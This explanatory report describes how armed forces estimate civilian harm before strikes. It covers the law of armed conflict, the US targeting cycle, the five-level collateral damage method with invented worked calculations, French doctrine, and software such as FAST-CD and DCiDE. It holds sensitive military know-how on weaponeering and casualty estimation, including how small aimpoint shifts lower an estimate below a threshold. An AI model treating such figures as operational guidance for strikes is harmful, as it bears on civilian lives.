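# Predicted weapon effects and human approval in military targeting

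## How a strike is proposed, assessed and approved

Before many air and artillery strikes, staff officers or software predict what the weapon will do to the target and to the people and buildings around it. A commander with authority over the strike then sees some version of that prediction and approves, changes or refuses the attack. This is part of what armed forces call targeting, which means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The US Air Force, in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, calls this work "inherently estimative and anticipatory", since matching a weapon to a target requires estimating the outcome.

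US procedures for assessing and approving strikes have shaped those of other forces. The US method for estimating civilian harm is approved for use in NATO combat operations and has influenced Australian practice, according to a Just Security article whose authors have served in military operations. The article warns that these procedures come mostly from counter-insurgency campaigns, and that many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength because strikes would come faster and the enemy could degrade the information behind each decision.

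### The legal duties behind the prediction

Three rules of the law of armed conflict require attackers to consider harm before they strike. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An ordinary office building is a civilian object, but it becomes a military objective if an armed group commands its fighters from there and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. It may stop being one when the fighters move out. US forces must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, according to the US Department of Defense's 2023 announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*.

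Under the duty to take precautions in attack, those preparing and carrying out a strike must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military. What is feasible depends partly on competing needs. A second surveillance drone over the target might help, but a commander who needs it more urgently elsewhere may not have to send it.

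Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a genuine military objective, if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, conclude that state practice has made this a customary rule in both international and non-international conflicts. It therefore applies to the United States, which has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the treaty that contains the rule. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), incidental civilian harm can be lawful only if the attackers took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

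The law requires planners to pick the less harmful of two bombs and commanders to refuse attacks they expect to cause excessive harm, so both need some estimate of the harm before a strike. In a later review, lawyers therefore assess proportionality by the harm the attacker expected, or should have expected, rather than the harm that occurred.

The best-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom a US tribunal tried after the Second World War. Rendulic had ordered scorched-earth destruction and the forced evacuation of civilians in northern Norway to slow an expected Soviet advance that never came. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* recounts that the judges considered the situation as it had appeared to him at the time, and ruled that his conclusion might have been faulty but was not criminal.

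An attack that its commander expected to kill forty civilians for a trivial gain is unlawful even if the building turns out to be empty. An attack that kills ten people may be lawful if no reasonable commander could have foreseen their deaths. Good faith alone does not make an attack lawful. An ICRC paper on cyber operations defines the "reasonable commander" as a trained and experienced person who uses, in good faith, information from all sources reasonably available. A wide gap between forecast and result may suggest that the analysis was unreasonable when the commander relied on it.

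According to the Just Security article, proportionality judgments are highly subjective because they compare civilian harm with military advantage, two unlike things that are both hard to measure. The article describes precautions as the more protective rule on the battlefield. If this is right, a prediction may do more good when it leads planners to choose a smaller bomb or a later hour than when it supports the final decision to approve or reject a strike.

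### One strike, from nomination to damage assessment

Suppose an armed group runs its radio network from a two-storey office building in a town. A clinic stands across the street, and a bakery with a flat above it is next door. The details of this example are invented, but it follows the steps in *JP 3-60* (2018), the US Department of Defense's manual for targeting by more than one military service. The manual divides targeting into a six-phase cycle: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing capabilities, deciding and assigning forces, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap, and staff often repeat them.

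The second phase leads to nomination. Analysts open an electronic folder on the building and record what it is, what it does for the enemy and which parts of it matter. Intelligence agencies may vet the target to check that the analysts have understood its function. The manual reserves this optional step for targets with a high risk of error or of mixed civilian and military use. A validation board then checks the building against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when the military may use force. A component of the force, such as the air component, can then nominate the building for a particular period. The joint force commander approves a list that ranks nominated targets by their priority for aircraft and weapons.

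Staff must also make a positive identification of the target. The US Joint Staff's briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) requires "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. Rules of engagement may specify the evidence needed. If no one can see the office, the rules might require two separate kinds of evidence, such as an intercepted phone call and earlier intelligence about a meeting there. Observers must also maintain the identification of a moving target. If a drone crew loses sight of the person it is following, it must identify that person again before anyone attacks.

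Next, planners compare the area with the no-strike list, the register of protected places. The clinic is on the list, as are schools, embassies and places of worship in most operations. Germany entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), to make clear that some places are listed for policy reasons and that attacking one does not always violate the law. In the invented case, nobody proposes to hit the clinic, but because it is nearby, the commander must still have the likely damage analysed and take steps to reduce it.

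The next step is weaponeering, which means choosing the weapon, fuze, aimpoint and method of delivery. The weaponeer enters the building's size, shape and hardness, the damage wanted, and the height and angle of the attack into computer models. The models predict the effect of a given weapon, such as a single 500-pound guided bomb, or the number of weapons needed. The US Department of Defense cautions that these predictions hold only for the conditions entered, and that relatively minor changes can invalidate them. The predictions also do not cover whether the aircraft will survive to reach the target, which analysts estimate separately.

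The collateral damage estimate covers everyone and everything other than the target. An analyst draws a circle on the map around the aimpoint. Its radius, called the collateral effects radius, is the distance from impact within which the risk of harm exceeds a set threshold, allowing for aiming and location errors. The area inside the circle is the collateral hazard area, and it includes both the clinic and the bakery. The analyst looks for changes to the strike that would leave them outside it. A delayed fuze lets the bomb burst inside the office, where the walls absorb some of the blast and fragments. A different attack heading throws more of the debris away from the clinic. Moving the aimpoint towards the far end of the building may also help. The US method has five levels of increasing detail, and only the last estimates the number of casualties.

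In this example, the clinic is excluded from the assessment but the bakery remains, so the analyst has to estimate civilian casualties. Standard population figures give six by day and four at night. A small pattern-of-life study, in which observers watch the street for several nights, finds only two people sleeping in the flat. The analyst therefore replaces the standard night figure and submits an estimate of six casualties by day and two at night.

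A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the file then goes to the target engagement authority (the "approver"), the commander empowered to approve this strike. If the casualty estimate is higher, the decision may go to a more senior officer. The US Department of Defense says a strike decision "will not be determined solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". The approver has to weigh two probable casualties against the value of silencing the radio network, and may ask for more surveillance, a smaller weapon or a different night. In this case, the approver authorizes a strike after midnight.

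Things can change between approval and release, so the crew or controller checks the identification again and watches for new arrivals. If an ambulance parks outside the office, or the fighters have plainly left, the attack may have to stop. After the bomb lands, a drone films the site and analysts make a first estimate of the damage, which may lead to a second strike if the bomb missed. The US Joint Staff also places an assessment of collateral damage at this stage, when staff can compare the prediction with the result.

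### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The strike on the radio network is deliberate targeting because staff knew about the building in advance and had days to study it and schedule the attack. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff identify too late to include in the plan, or that they knew about but had not chosen for the current cycle, usually the present 24 hours. The time available can be as short as minutes. The distinction depends on planning time, and the US Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. The terms are now common among allies, and the Australian Defence Force replaced its own terms, "planned" and "immediate", to match them in *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022).

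If the same office has no folder, and a drone crew sees men carry rocket launchers through the door and load a van outside, the force works through a compressed sequence called find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It has to detect the men, establish who and where they are, keep them in view, choose a weapon, estimate collateral damage, obtain approval and strike, possibly before the van leaves. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can perform nearly the whole sequence alone, with a much shorter approval process.

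The legal duties stay the same when time is short, but less is feasible in four minutes than in four days. The US Department of Defense asks for the same general standards of rigour in both cases but accepts that analysts may know a dynamic target in less detail. When there is no time for the full estimate, a pilot, drone operator or ground controller can make a shortened one in the field. There may be no pattern-of-life study of the flat above the bakery, and perhaps nobody involved knows that the flat exists. Civilians are at greatest risk when the time for deliberation is shortest, according to an article in Just Security.

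### What an impact preview can answer

An impact preview is whatever an approver sees of a weapon's expected effects before release. It may be a number, a map overlay or a risk grade, and it can be very brief. ISMLLW's *Targeting*, a set of training slides from a society for military law, includes a sample target card for a headquarters with the line "CDE: 5 (D:250, N:12)", which apparently means 250 casualties by day and 12 by night at the fifth level of the estimate. The card also names the bomb and the purpose of the strike, and restricts the attack to night-time. An approver can see from the casualty figures why the hour matters, but not how the analyst reached them.

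People looking at such a display may ask whether this is the right target, what the weapon will do, or whether the harm is acceptable. The US Joint Staff separates these issues in the five questions it sets before an engagement. The first is whether the attacker can positively identify the object. The next three are which civilians or civilian objects are within the area the weapon would affect, whether another weapon or method would spare them, and, if not, how many casualties to expect. The last is whether the harm is excessive and whether the decision should go to a higher level of command.

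An impact preview estimates what the weapon will do, assuming the target has been correctly identified. If the office in the invented strike were really a tax office, the blast calculation could be sound and the strike would still be a disaster. The casualty figure would probably be wrong too, since analysts who think everyone inside is a fighter have no reason to count them as civilians. The preview also cannot determine whether the harm is acceptable, because it does not measure the military advantage. Two expected deaths may be excessive for a minor radio relay but not for a headquarters about to launch an attack.

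### Trusting, rejecting and checking a prediction

Impact previews long predate the current wave of artificial intelligence, and many don't use AI at all. They are now used alongside decision-support systems, which are software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations but leaves the formal decision to a person. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines reports of the Israeli military's use of such systems to identify, select and nominate targets, and argues that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight. Its argument covers much more than impact previews. Picking the wrong building is a different kind of software failure from misjudging a blast radius, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

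Automation bias means following a machine's output even though the available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, an approver would be biased if they accepted a "low risk" grade while live video showed patients queuing outside a nearby clinic. Agreeing with the machine does not by itself prove bias, because the machine may be right.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's output when it is right or trust it less than equally good human advice. An approver might dismiss an accurate warning about the bakery because it came from a computer, but accept the same warning from an experienced analyst. In a real strike, such an override can be hard to distinguish from sound judgment until someone establishes whether the machine was right.

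Calibration is the match between predicted and actual results over many cases. If analysts forecast an average of two civilian casualties across a hundred strikes, and careful counts afterwards also average two, the forecasts are well calibrated on average. A single strike is weak evidence of calibration, because an estimate of two can be reasonable even if nobody dies or five people do. Calibration also does not directly affect how approvers behave, since they can ignore an excellent forecast or rely on a poor one.

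### The kinds of evidence

A prediction's accuracy and its influence on the decision are separate questions, and different sources help answer each. Official manuals set out how staff should calculate harm and who should approve a strike, but not how closely people follow the procedure under pressure. Software demonstrations show what an approver could see on a screen, usually in conditions the developer chose. Strike records come closest to testing whether predictions are calibrated, provided that someone counted the dead properly, but they cover only strikes that went ahead. Investigations can reconstruct a single decision in detail and find where it failed, but because they deal mostly with failures, they don't show how common such failures are.

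Exercises and wartime testimony indicate the speed and volume of targeting and how long people had to review strikes, but witnesses may have reasons to defend or condemn what they describe, and exercises involve no real deaths. Controlled experiments can isolate cause. Researchers give one group a casualty estimate, algorithmic advice or a new display, withhold it from another, and compare the two groups' choices. This is the most direct way to learn whether a preview changes a decision, but the targets are invented and participants do not face the consequences of their choices.

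## How the official method calculates expected harm

The analyst in the hypothetical strike on the radio office estimated six casualties by day and two at night. Staff calculate such figures using tables, circles and multiplication, with or without software. The fullest public account of the procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), instruction CJCSI 3160.01B, which the US military first limited to official users and later released.

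Newer versions have replaced the 2015 version, so some of the rules described here may have changed. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) cites version C, dated April 2018. A restricted version D followed in 2021, and the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites version E, dated 31 July 2024. The method still centres on five levels, and the school teaches each in its own lesson, with one hour for level 1 and three for level 5. The course takes five days, and students must score 80% in both a practical and a written exam. They work with casualty worksheets and tables of radii, and have their lesson on automated tools only after the exams.

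The radii come from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. A joint technical group turns this material into tables and reissues them every year on a classified network. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the tables as a conservative picture of the risk, but warn analysts and commanders not to treat them as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data".

### Five questions and five levels

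US staff must answer five questions before an engagement, and they work through them in five levels of analysis. At Level 1, they identify the target and determine what lies within the weapon's reach. At Levels 2, 3 and 4, they look for another weapon or method that would spare the people and buildings nearby. At Level 5, they estimate the number of casualties and determine whether the decision must go to a higher commander.

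Analysts only have to confirm that someone else has identified the target, and they stop if nobody has. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note in a footnote that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If that is right, the calculation does not cover the most common cause of these incidents.

At levels 1 to 4, the analyst takes a collateral effects radius from the tables, draws the hazard area and looks for civilians or civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the call is "low" and the analysis stops. The method then supports the strike, provided the crew keeps to the restrictions for that level. If there are civilians or civilian objects inside, the call is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, so only level 5 can end in a final "high". The hazard area is usually smaller at the next level, because the radius there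 describes a particular weapon used in a particular way.

Level 1 uses a single radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory, so a "low" result leaves the crew free to use nearly any of them. The analyst measures the radius from the edge of the target's outline, or from the aimpoint if the target is a single point. The analyst also checks whether civilians as well as the enemy use or staff the target, and whether hitting it or something nearby could release chemicals, radiation or floodwater. A target with both civilian and military uses always needs a level 5 casualty estimate, however far it is from other structures.

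Level 2 restricts the strike to guided weapons, so assessments of unguided bombs and artillery skip this level. It uses two radii, one for weapons with a single warhead and one for cluster weapons, and each is broadly the largest in its class. Before anyone has chosen aimpoints, the analyst can measure from the outline of the whole facility. Once aimpoints are chosen, the analyst can measure from each one, which gives a smaller area.

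At level 3 the analyst must specify the warhead and the fuze. For many guided bombs, the table gives a larger distance for fragments from a burst on the surface or in the air, and a smaller one for earth and rubble thrown out when a delayed fuze lets the bomb bury itself or enter a solid building before it explodes. The distance also depends on the type of aircraft for unguided bombs, and on the gun, shell, range and method of aiming for artillery. If an outdoor place such as a market or a playground lies inside the level 3 circle, the final call must be level 5, since nothing there would shelter people from fragments.

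Level 4 is based on the assumption that the remaining civilians are indoors, where the main danger to them is the collapse of the building. The radius therefore depends on how well the building's construction resists blast. If analysts can't tell how a building is made, they use an average value for "unknown" construction. Bombs must normally burst inside the target or completely below ground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff strongly discourage unguided bombs and artillery at this level and exclude cluster weapons.

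Each successive level leaves the crew with fewer options. A delayed fuze may do less damage to the target than the commander wanted, and a fixed attack heading may take the aircraft over air defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as balancing risks to the mission, to friendly forces and to civilians. A "low" at level 4 also depends on more things going as planned than a "low" at level 1. For example, if an armourer sets the fuze to burst on contact, the level 4 radius no longer applies.

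### What "low" means

At levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a chance of less than 10% that a person will be seriously wounded, mainly by fragments. The reference person stands unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. A serious wound is one that incapacitates the person and requires treatment at a medical facility. The instruction has no separate threshold for a child.

A strike with a "low" call can therefore still cause casualties. Suppose forty people are waiting for a bus just outside a level 3 circle. If the bomb lands on its aimpoint, their risk may be slight, because the radius includes a margin for error. If it lands at the edge of that margin closest to them, each person could have just under a one in ten chance of being seriously wounded, for an average of almost four serious wounds.

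Level 4 has a different threshold, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff word in two ways. The main text limits the extent of blast damage to neighbouring buildings, to "less than 1 percent fractional structural damage". The appendices instead limit the probability of such damage to less than 1%. Under either wording, the purpose is to protect the people inside from falling walls and roofs. But the Joint Chiefs also acknowledge that nobody had characterized the effects of debris driven by the blast, although observers in real operations had found it a significant hazard. How well a building protects people from fragments also depends on the thickness of its walls and the number of windows.

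At level 5, "low" means the estimated casualties do not exceed the casualty threshold for the operation. If the threshold is ten, a strike with ten expected casualties is "low". An approver who sees the word without the level cannot tell whether it means a small chance of a wound or ten expected casualties.

### Drawing the hazard area

This section uses the bombing of the radio office as a worked example. All the numbers are invented and don't describe a real weapon. Distances are in feet because the US worksheet uses feet.

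Two errors affect where the bomb explodes in relation to the target. Delivery error is the scatter of weapons around the aimpoint, and the method measures it as the radius within which 90% should land. Target location error is the gap between the recorded coordinates and the target's true position, again at 90%. Suppose the delivery error is 30 feet and the target location error is 40 feet. The method combines them by root sum of squares:

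total error = √(30² + 40²) = √2,500 = 50 feet

The total is less than 70 feet because two independent errors rarely both reach their limits in the same direction. Even when everything works normally, about one bomb in ten would land more than 50 feet from the true target.

The collateral effects radius combines this total error with the distance at which the weapon's effects fall to the threshold. Adding the two is enough to show the principle. The bakery's nearest wall is 50 feet from the aimpoint, and the nearest wall of the clinic across the street is 150 feet away.

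- At level 1 the radius is 1,000 feet, and at level 2 it is 500 feet. Both buildings are inside each time, so both calls are "high".
- At level 3, a bomb that bursts on the surface has an effects radius of 350 feet. Adding 50 gives 400 feet, and the call is "high".
- Still at level 3, a delayed fuze cuts the effects radius to 200 feet. The total is 250 feet, and the call is "high" again.
- At level 4, the effects radius for blast against this kind of building is 70 feet. The total is 120 feet, which leaves the clinic outside the hazard area and the bakery inside. The call is "high" and the analyst goes on to level 5.

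The error allowance makes up an eighth of the surface-burst radius but more than 40% of the level 4 radius. As the analysis gets finer, the result depends more on knowing where the target is. With a target location error of 120 feet, the total error would be about 124 feet and the level 4 radius about 194 feet, which would put the clinic back inside the radius.

Analysts don't normally do this calculation, because the published radii already allow for the errors. For guided weapons, the tables use the least accurate guidance system that fits the warhead, which makes the radii somewhat conservative. The radii also assume that the target's coordinates are accurate to a certain standard. If the office's coordinates fell short of that standard, the circle on the map would be too small, and the map would not show the error.

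### Counting the people inside

A level 5 estimate takes one line of a worksheet for each affected place. The analyst multiplies length by width by number of floors to get the floor area, and estimates what fraction of it lies inside the hazard area, to the nearest 5%. A table then supplies the number of people per 1,000 square feet for that type of place by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces these population tables for different countries and regions. The last ingredient is the casualty factor, which is the share of those people likely to become casualties. The formula is:

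casualties = (affected area ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. For people indoors, the analyst divides the circle at half its radius. If any part of the building lies in the inner half, the factor is 1.0, so everyone in the affected area counts as a casualty. If the building touches only the outer half, the factor is 0.25. For people outdoors, the factor is always 1.0, and the analyst uses the larger level 3 circle.

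The bakery and the flat above it each measure 40 by 30 feet, or 1,200 square feet, and both lie wholly within the circle of 120-foot radius. The nearest wall is 50 feet from the aimpoint, which is less than half the radius (60 feet), so the casualty factor is 1.0. The invented population table lists 3.5 people per 1,000 square feet in a shop by day and none at night, and one person per 1,000 square feet in a flat by day and three at night.

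By day, the shop contributes 1.2 × 3.5 × 1.0 = 4.2 casualties and the flat contributes 1.2 × 1 × 1.0 = 1.2. The sum is 5.4, which the analyst rounds up to six. At night, only the flat counts, and it contributes 1.2 × 3 × 1.0 = 3.6, which rounds up to four. These calculations use the standard figures from the original example. In that example, the observers' count of two people in the flat replaced the night figure, since the rules allow better local information to override the table.

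"Casualty" here means anyone injured or killed, so an approver who reads an estimate of two casualties cannot tell how many deaths the analyst expects.

The worksheet also has rules for special cases. The analyst counts civilians who work inside a target with both civilian and military uses, at a factor of 1.0. The total includes civilians whom the enemy has forced or tricked into acting as human shields, and those whose status is unknown, but excludes voluntary shields. The analyst leaves out buildings that other structures protect from the weapon. Specialist agencies add their own estimates when a strike could cause a chemical plume or a flood.

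### How far the answer moves

The estimate can change severalfold depending on who is in the building, even when the bomb, the aimpoint and the building stay the same, as the table below shows. The last column repeats the calculation with the aimpoint 15 feet further from the bakery, which puts the nearest wall 65 feet away, in the outer half of the circle.

| Assumed occupancy | People in the building | Estimate, original aimpoint | Estimate, aimpoint moved 15 feet |
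|---|---|---|---|
| Standard table, day | 5.4 | 6 | 2 |
| Standard table, night | 3.6 | 4 | 1 |
| Two people asleep in the flat | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two asleep, three bakers on an early shift | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Twelve people, after displaced relatives move in | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Eighteen people at a holiday meal | 18 | 18 | 5 |

A population table that treats a bakery as a shop will show it as empty at night, although bakers often start work before dawn. Observers who leave at 2 a.m. would miss the bakers, and a strike at 4 a.m. would hit a building with five people in it instead of two.

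Occupancy can also change who makes the decision. Suppose the casualty threshold is five. If the estimates are six casualties by day and two at night, the call is "low" with the restriction "Night attack only". If twelve people are in the flat around the clock, every estimate exceeds the threshold and the call is "high". Under the 2015 rules, the US secretary of defense or the president had to approve such a strike, unless they had delegated that authority.

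The last column shows a weakness in having only two casualty factors. The method counts everyone in the affected area if the nearest wall is 59 feet from the aimpoint, but only a quarter of them if it is 61 feet away. No real explosion becomes four times less dangerous over two feet. Using only two factors makes the method quick and ensures that two analysts with the same measurements get the same answer, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff value because it gives commanders a common standard. But moving the aimpoint 15 feet can lower the daytime estimate from six to two, below the threshold, when the danger to the bakery's customers may have changed much less. The bomb must also still be able to destroy the radio room from the new aimpoint. Here the planners kept the original one.

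### What the method leaves out

The calculation assumes that the weapon works. It does not account for malfunctions, unknown delivery errors, or a pilot who changes tactics on the way in. The 50 feet of error in the example covers only ordinary scatter. A bomb whose guidance fails may land several streets away, among people the analyst had no reason to count.

It also omits people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and the occupants of passing cars. But if intelligence points to a parade, a football match or rush-hour traffic, the analyst has to include those people at level 5. Who counts as predictable therefore depends on how much is known about the street. Without a pattern-of-life study, the analyst can't predict even a queue that forms outside the bakery every morning.

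The casualty figure also excludes secondary explosions, because no one can measure or predict them consistently. If the fighters keep rockets in the basement of the radio office, the second blast could be larger than the first. The commander should still consider this risk.

The radii assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that on flat, open ground the true distance can be significantly greater than the published one. The method does not count the shells that artillery crews fire to find the range. It requires no formal estimate for tank guns, helicopter rockets or most aircraft cannon, on the grounds that their danger comes more from where the rounds fall than from the size of each explosion, but the law still applies to these weapons. The method also does not limit the right of self-defence, including when troops are already under fire.

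Other features of the method raise its estimates. The group that makes the tables rounds the radii up, the population figures reflect standard maximum densities, and an analyst who is unsure about the surrounding buildings may treat them all as the weakest type. This is why the method is called conservative. But rounding up a radius can't make up for a crowd that nobody saw, and the two errors don't cancel out in any known proportion. Strike records would be needed to show whether the estimates run high or low in practice.

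### Old pictures and hurried estimates

Analysts find nearby buildings by studying images of the area, which the instruction calls for to be no older than 90 days. The joint force commander or a formal representative may extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change around the target. If analysts have no images from the last 90 days, they must tell the commander about the added risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) had the same two limits, but its only condition for the extension was that there were no signs of change, and it did not name anyone who had to grant it.

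In a war that displaces people, the number of civilians in a place can change a lot in ninety days. A family can put up a tent in an afternoon, which new images would show, but a school can become a shelter without looking any different from above. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the estimates "perishable" and allow a figure based on local observation to stand only while someone maintains the identification and pattern-of-life information behind it.

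"Field estimate" is the official term for the shortened estimate that aircrew, artillery observers or ground controllers make in dynamic targeting. They usually give it by voice, but they still work from the official concepts and tables, and someone in the chain of approval must be a certified analyst. They should also leave a record for later review. The instruction describes this as a "degraded mode" that can increase risk.

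Field estimates typically may not include level 4, so an observer usually has to use the larger open-ground radii and can't shrink the circle to account for the protection of walls. This is a sensible safeguard, since judging a building's construction takes time and good intelligence. It doesn't help the observer determine who is inside the circle, which the estimate also depends on.

Moving targets are harder still, because the tables assume the accuracy that a weapon achieves against a fixed target, and the hazard area moves with the vehicle until the bomb explodes. One permitted technique is to draw a circle around each civilian building along the likely route instead of around the target. A strike within any of these circles gets a "high" call. The crew then needs reasonable confidence that the vehicle will be outside all of them when the weapon hits. The vehicle's position at that point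 depends on its speed, the weapon's time of flight and any delay between clearance and launch.

### What the commander must see

The commander receives the estimate as an annotated image of the target with a short line of results. The line gives the level of analysis reached, the call of "low" or "high", the class of weapon, any restrictions on warhead, fuze or heading, and, if the analysis reached level 5, the casualty estimates. For the radio office, it would read roughly "level 5, low, guided bomb with a delayed fuze, six casualties by day and two at night, night attack only". A target with several aimpoints normally gets the call of its worst aimpoint.

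Besides this line, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require that someone tell the commander, on the graphic or aloud, about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind the steps taken to reduce harm, including where the supporting information came from and how good it is. Any pattern-of-life data used in a level 5 estimate must appear on the graphic. If a chemical plant or similar hazard is nearby, the graphic must carry a warning box even when the chosen weapon's effects should not reach it, because the weapon could hit it by mistake. Staff must never present the casualty figure as a precise count.

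However, the result line has no space for a range. "Two at night" looks the same whether it rests on several nights of observation or on a regional table. To learn how uncertain the estimate is, the approver has to look for the annotation or remember what the analyst said. The instruction treats either form of warning as sufficient, although an uncertainty mentioned once in a briefing is easier to forget than a figure that stays on the screen.

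### The French version

French doctrine uses the same five levels. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by the French armed forces' centre for joint doctrine (CICDE), describes the method as totally interoperable with that of the United States and NATO. The Joint Targeting School lists France's national targeting centre at Creil among the schools that use its course, along with others in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands and a NATO centre in Britain.

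The French text assigns each level of the calculation to an echelon of command, so a strike that needs a finer analysis also needs a more senior approver. CICDE therefore presents the method as a way to find out who may authorize a strike, and states that the estimate itself neither permits nor forbids one. Under US rules, by contrast, the orders for each operation determine who has that authority.

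France also treats the acceptable risk to civilians as a policy choice, which the defence staff makes for each theatre of operations. The doctrine gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% as examples. The highest is a hundred times the lowest, a large difference for anyone living near a target, but a "low" call would not show which figure applied. The chosen figure stays constant from level 1 to level 4, and tighter restrictions on the weapon make up for the shorter distance to civilians. The US method instead fixes 10% for the first three levels and switches to structural damage at the fourth.

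At level 2, French doctrine still requires analysts to check whether the target is large enough for the weapon's accuracy. The US method had a similar test in 2009 but dropped it in 2015. At level 5, CICDE warns approvers that the risk is no longer constant and that using the weapon will cause collateral damage, whereas a US analyst could label the same strike "low".

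## What the software shows the approver

The official method gives the commander an annotated image and a short line of results. Early programs showed little more than a bomb's reach on a map. The newest programs put the suspected target, the available weapons and the order to strike on one screen, which can make it harder to tell what each number means.

### From rings to "bugsplat"

In early estimates, US analysts laid rings over a map to mark how far a bomb's fragments would fly. *The limits of destruction* (Christensen, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the history of collateral damage, describes the programs that followed the 1991 Gulf War. The first, Basic Collateral Damage, modelled blast and fragments, including ricochets, on flat ground without trees or buildings.

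Its designers could not simply reuse the weaponeering models. Those models tend to underestimate damage, so that the chosen weapon will probably do at least what the planner wanted, and they ignore fragments that land far from the target. An estimate of civilian harm should err high instead, so a "conservative" figure is low for damage to the target but high for harm to civilians.

The next program, the Collateral Damage Estimation Tool, worked in three dimensions but was slow. US forces used it in the 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. Christensen cites the scholar Sarah Sewall, who wrote that its casualty estimate determined how much political scrutiny a target received and eventually drove the whole targeting process. If so, a displayed number strongly influenced decisions well before militaries used AI for targeting, whether or not the number was right.

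For targets that had to be struck quickly, engineers built the Fast Assessment Strike Tool for Collateral Damage, or FAST-CD. It used the type and size of bomb, the aircraft and its altitude to draw the predicted damage as an irregular blob on a flat map. The blobs looked like squashed insects, so users called the program "Bugsplat". A run took five to ten minutes, according to The Seattle Times' *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003). Planners who doubted the result could send the strike to the centre that had developed the program, but a review there took at least four hours.

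Accounts of its early use conflict. Christensen dates its first use to the 1998 strikes on Iraq and describes widespread use in Afghanistan from 2001. The Seattle Times reported in February 2003 that the military had approved the program only two months earlier, and quoted Sewall saying that nobody had yet used it for actual targeting. The two accounts may describe different versions.

Officials told The Seattle Times that the finer picture could embolden commanders to order bigger bombs than they would have chosen with a cruder model. Suppose a circle with a 300-foot radius around an aimpoint takes in a school 250 feet to the north. The finer model's blob for the same bomb reaches 300 feet to the east and west but only 180 feet to the north, so the school falls outside it and the planner has no reason to switch to a smaller weapon. The circle was needlessly restrictive if the model is right,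 but if the model is wrong, the school has lost a margin of safety that the circle provided by accident. A more accurate preview can therefore permit more force, and its net effect on civilians depends on how commanders use it.

Brigadier General Charles Dunlap, a senior Air Force lawyer, warned in the same article against handing a commander's judgment to computers. He also expected the programs to record the options, so that officers who departed from the output would have to explain themselves. Such a record helps investigators, but it may also make agreeing with the computer safer for an officer's career. Emery goes further in *Probabilities towards death*, arguing that US military decision-making has moved from practical judgment to "a computational techno-ethics". Emery's argument is an interpretation of two cases of US military algorithms and doesn't measure how often a display changed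 an approver's mind.

The US military published a simplified version of such a display two weeks before the invasion of Iraq. In the briefing slides *Targeting and Collateral Damage* (2003), a "maximum weapon effects area" covers a military headquarters and some civilian housing, and the assessment is "High Potential for Collateral Damage". The next slide lists smaller weapons, different fuzes, shifted aimpoints, restricted attack angles and better timing. The area is now smaller, and the assessment is "Low". Neither slide gives a number of people or a probability. The second also includes the assurance that "in every case, desired weapons effects are achieved", although these changes can weaken the effect on the target.

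A senior official at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, told Human Rights Watch that staff still estimated collateral damage for strikes on targets that appeared during the fighting, but did so very quickly, with the help of software. The ICRC reproduces the interview in its casebook.

### DCiDE

The current US program is the Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation tool, or DCiDE. According to Defense Daily, a 2019 US Air Force document stated that the "joint community has mandated use" of the tool to analyse collateral damage from kinetic weapons, such as bombs and missiles.

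DCiDE works inside a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report for fiscal year 2023 from the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), lists the steps. The user locates and characterizes the target, chooses a weapon, measures the target's coordinates precisely, estimates collateral damage with DCiDE, and sends finished graphics to a database. A new version in development that year would let users view the scene in three dimensions without special hardware.

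CENTCOM told Defense Daily that the official method is neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that tools such as DCiDE "require direct input from trained analysts". By that account, a person is responsible for the input, but the input can still be wrong. If an analyst enters a bakery as an ordinary shop, the software will produce the wrong night-time figure, however fast it runs.

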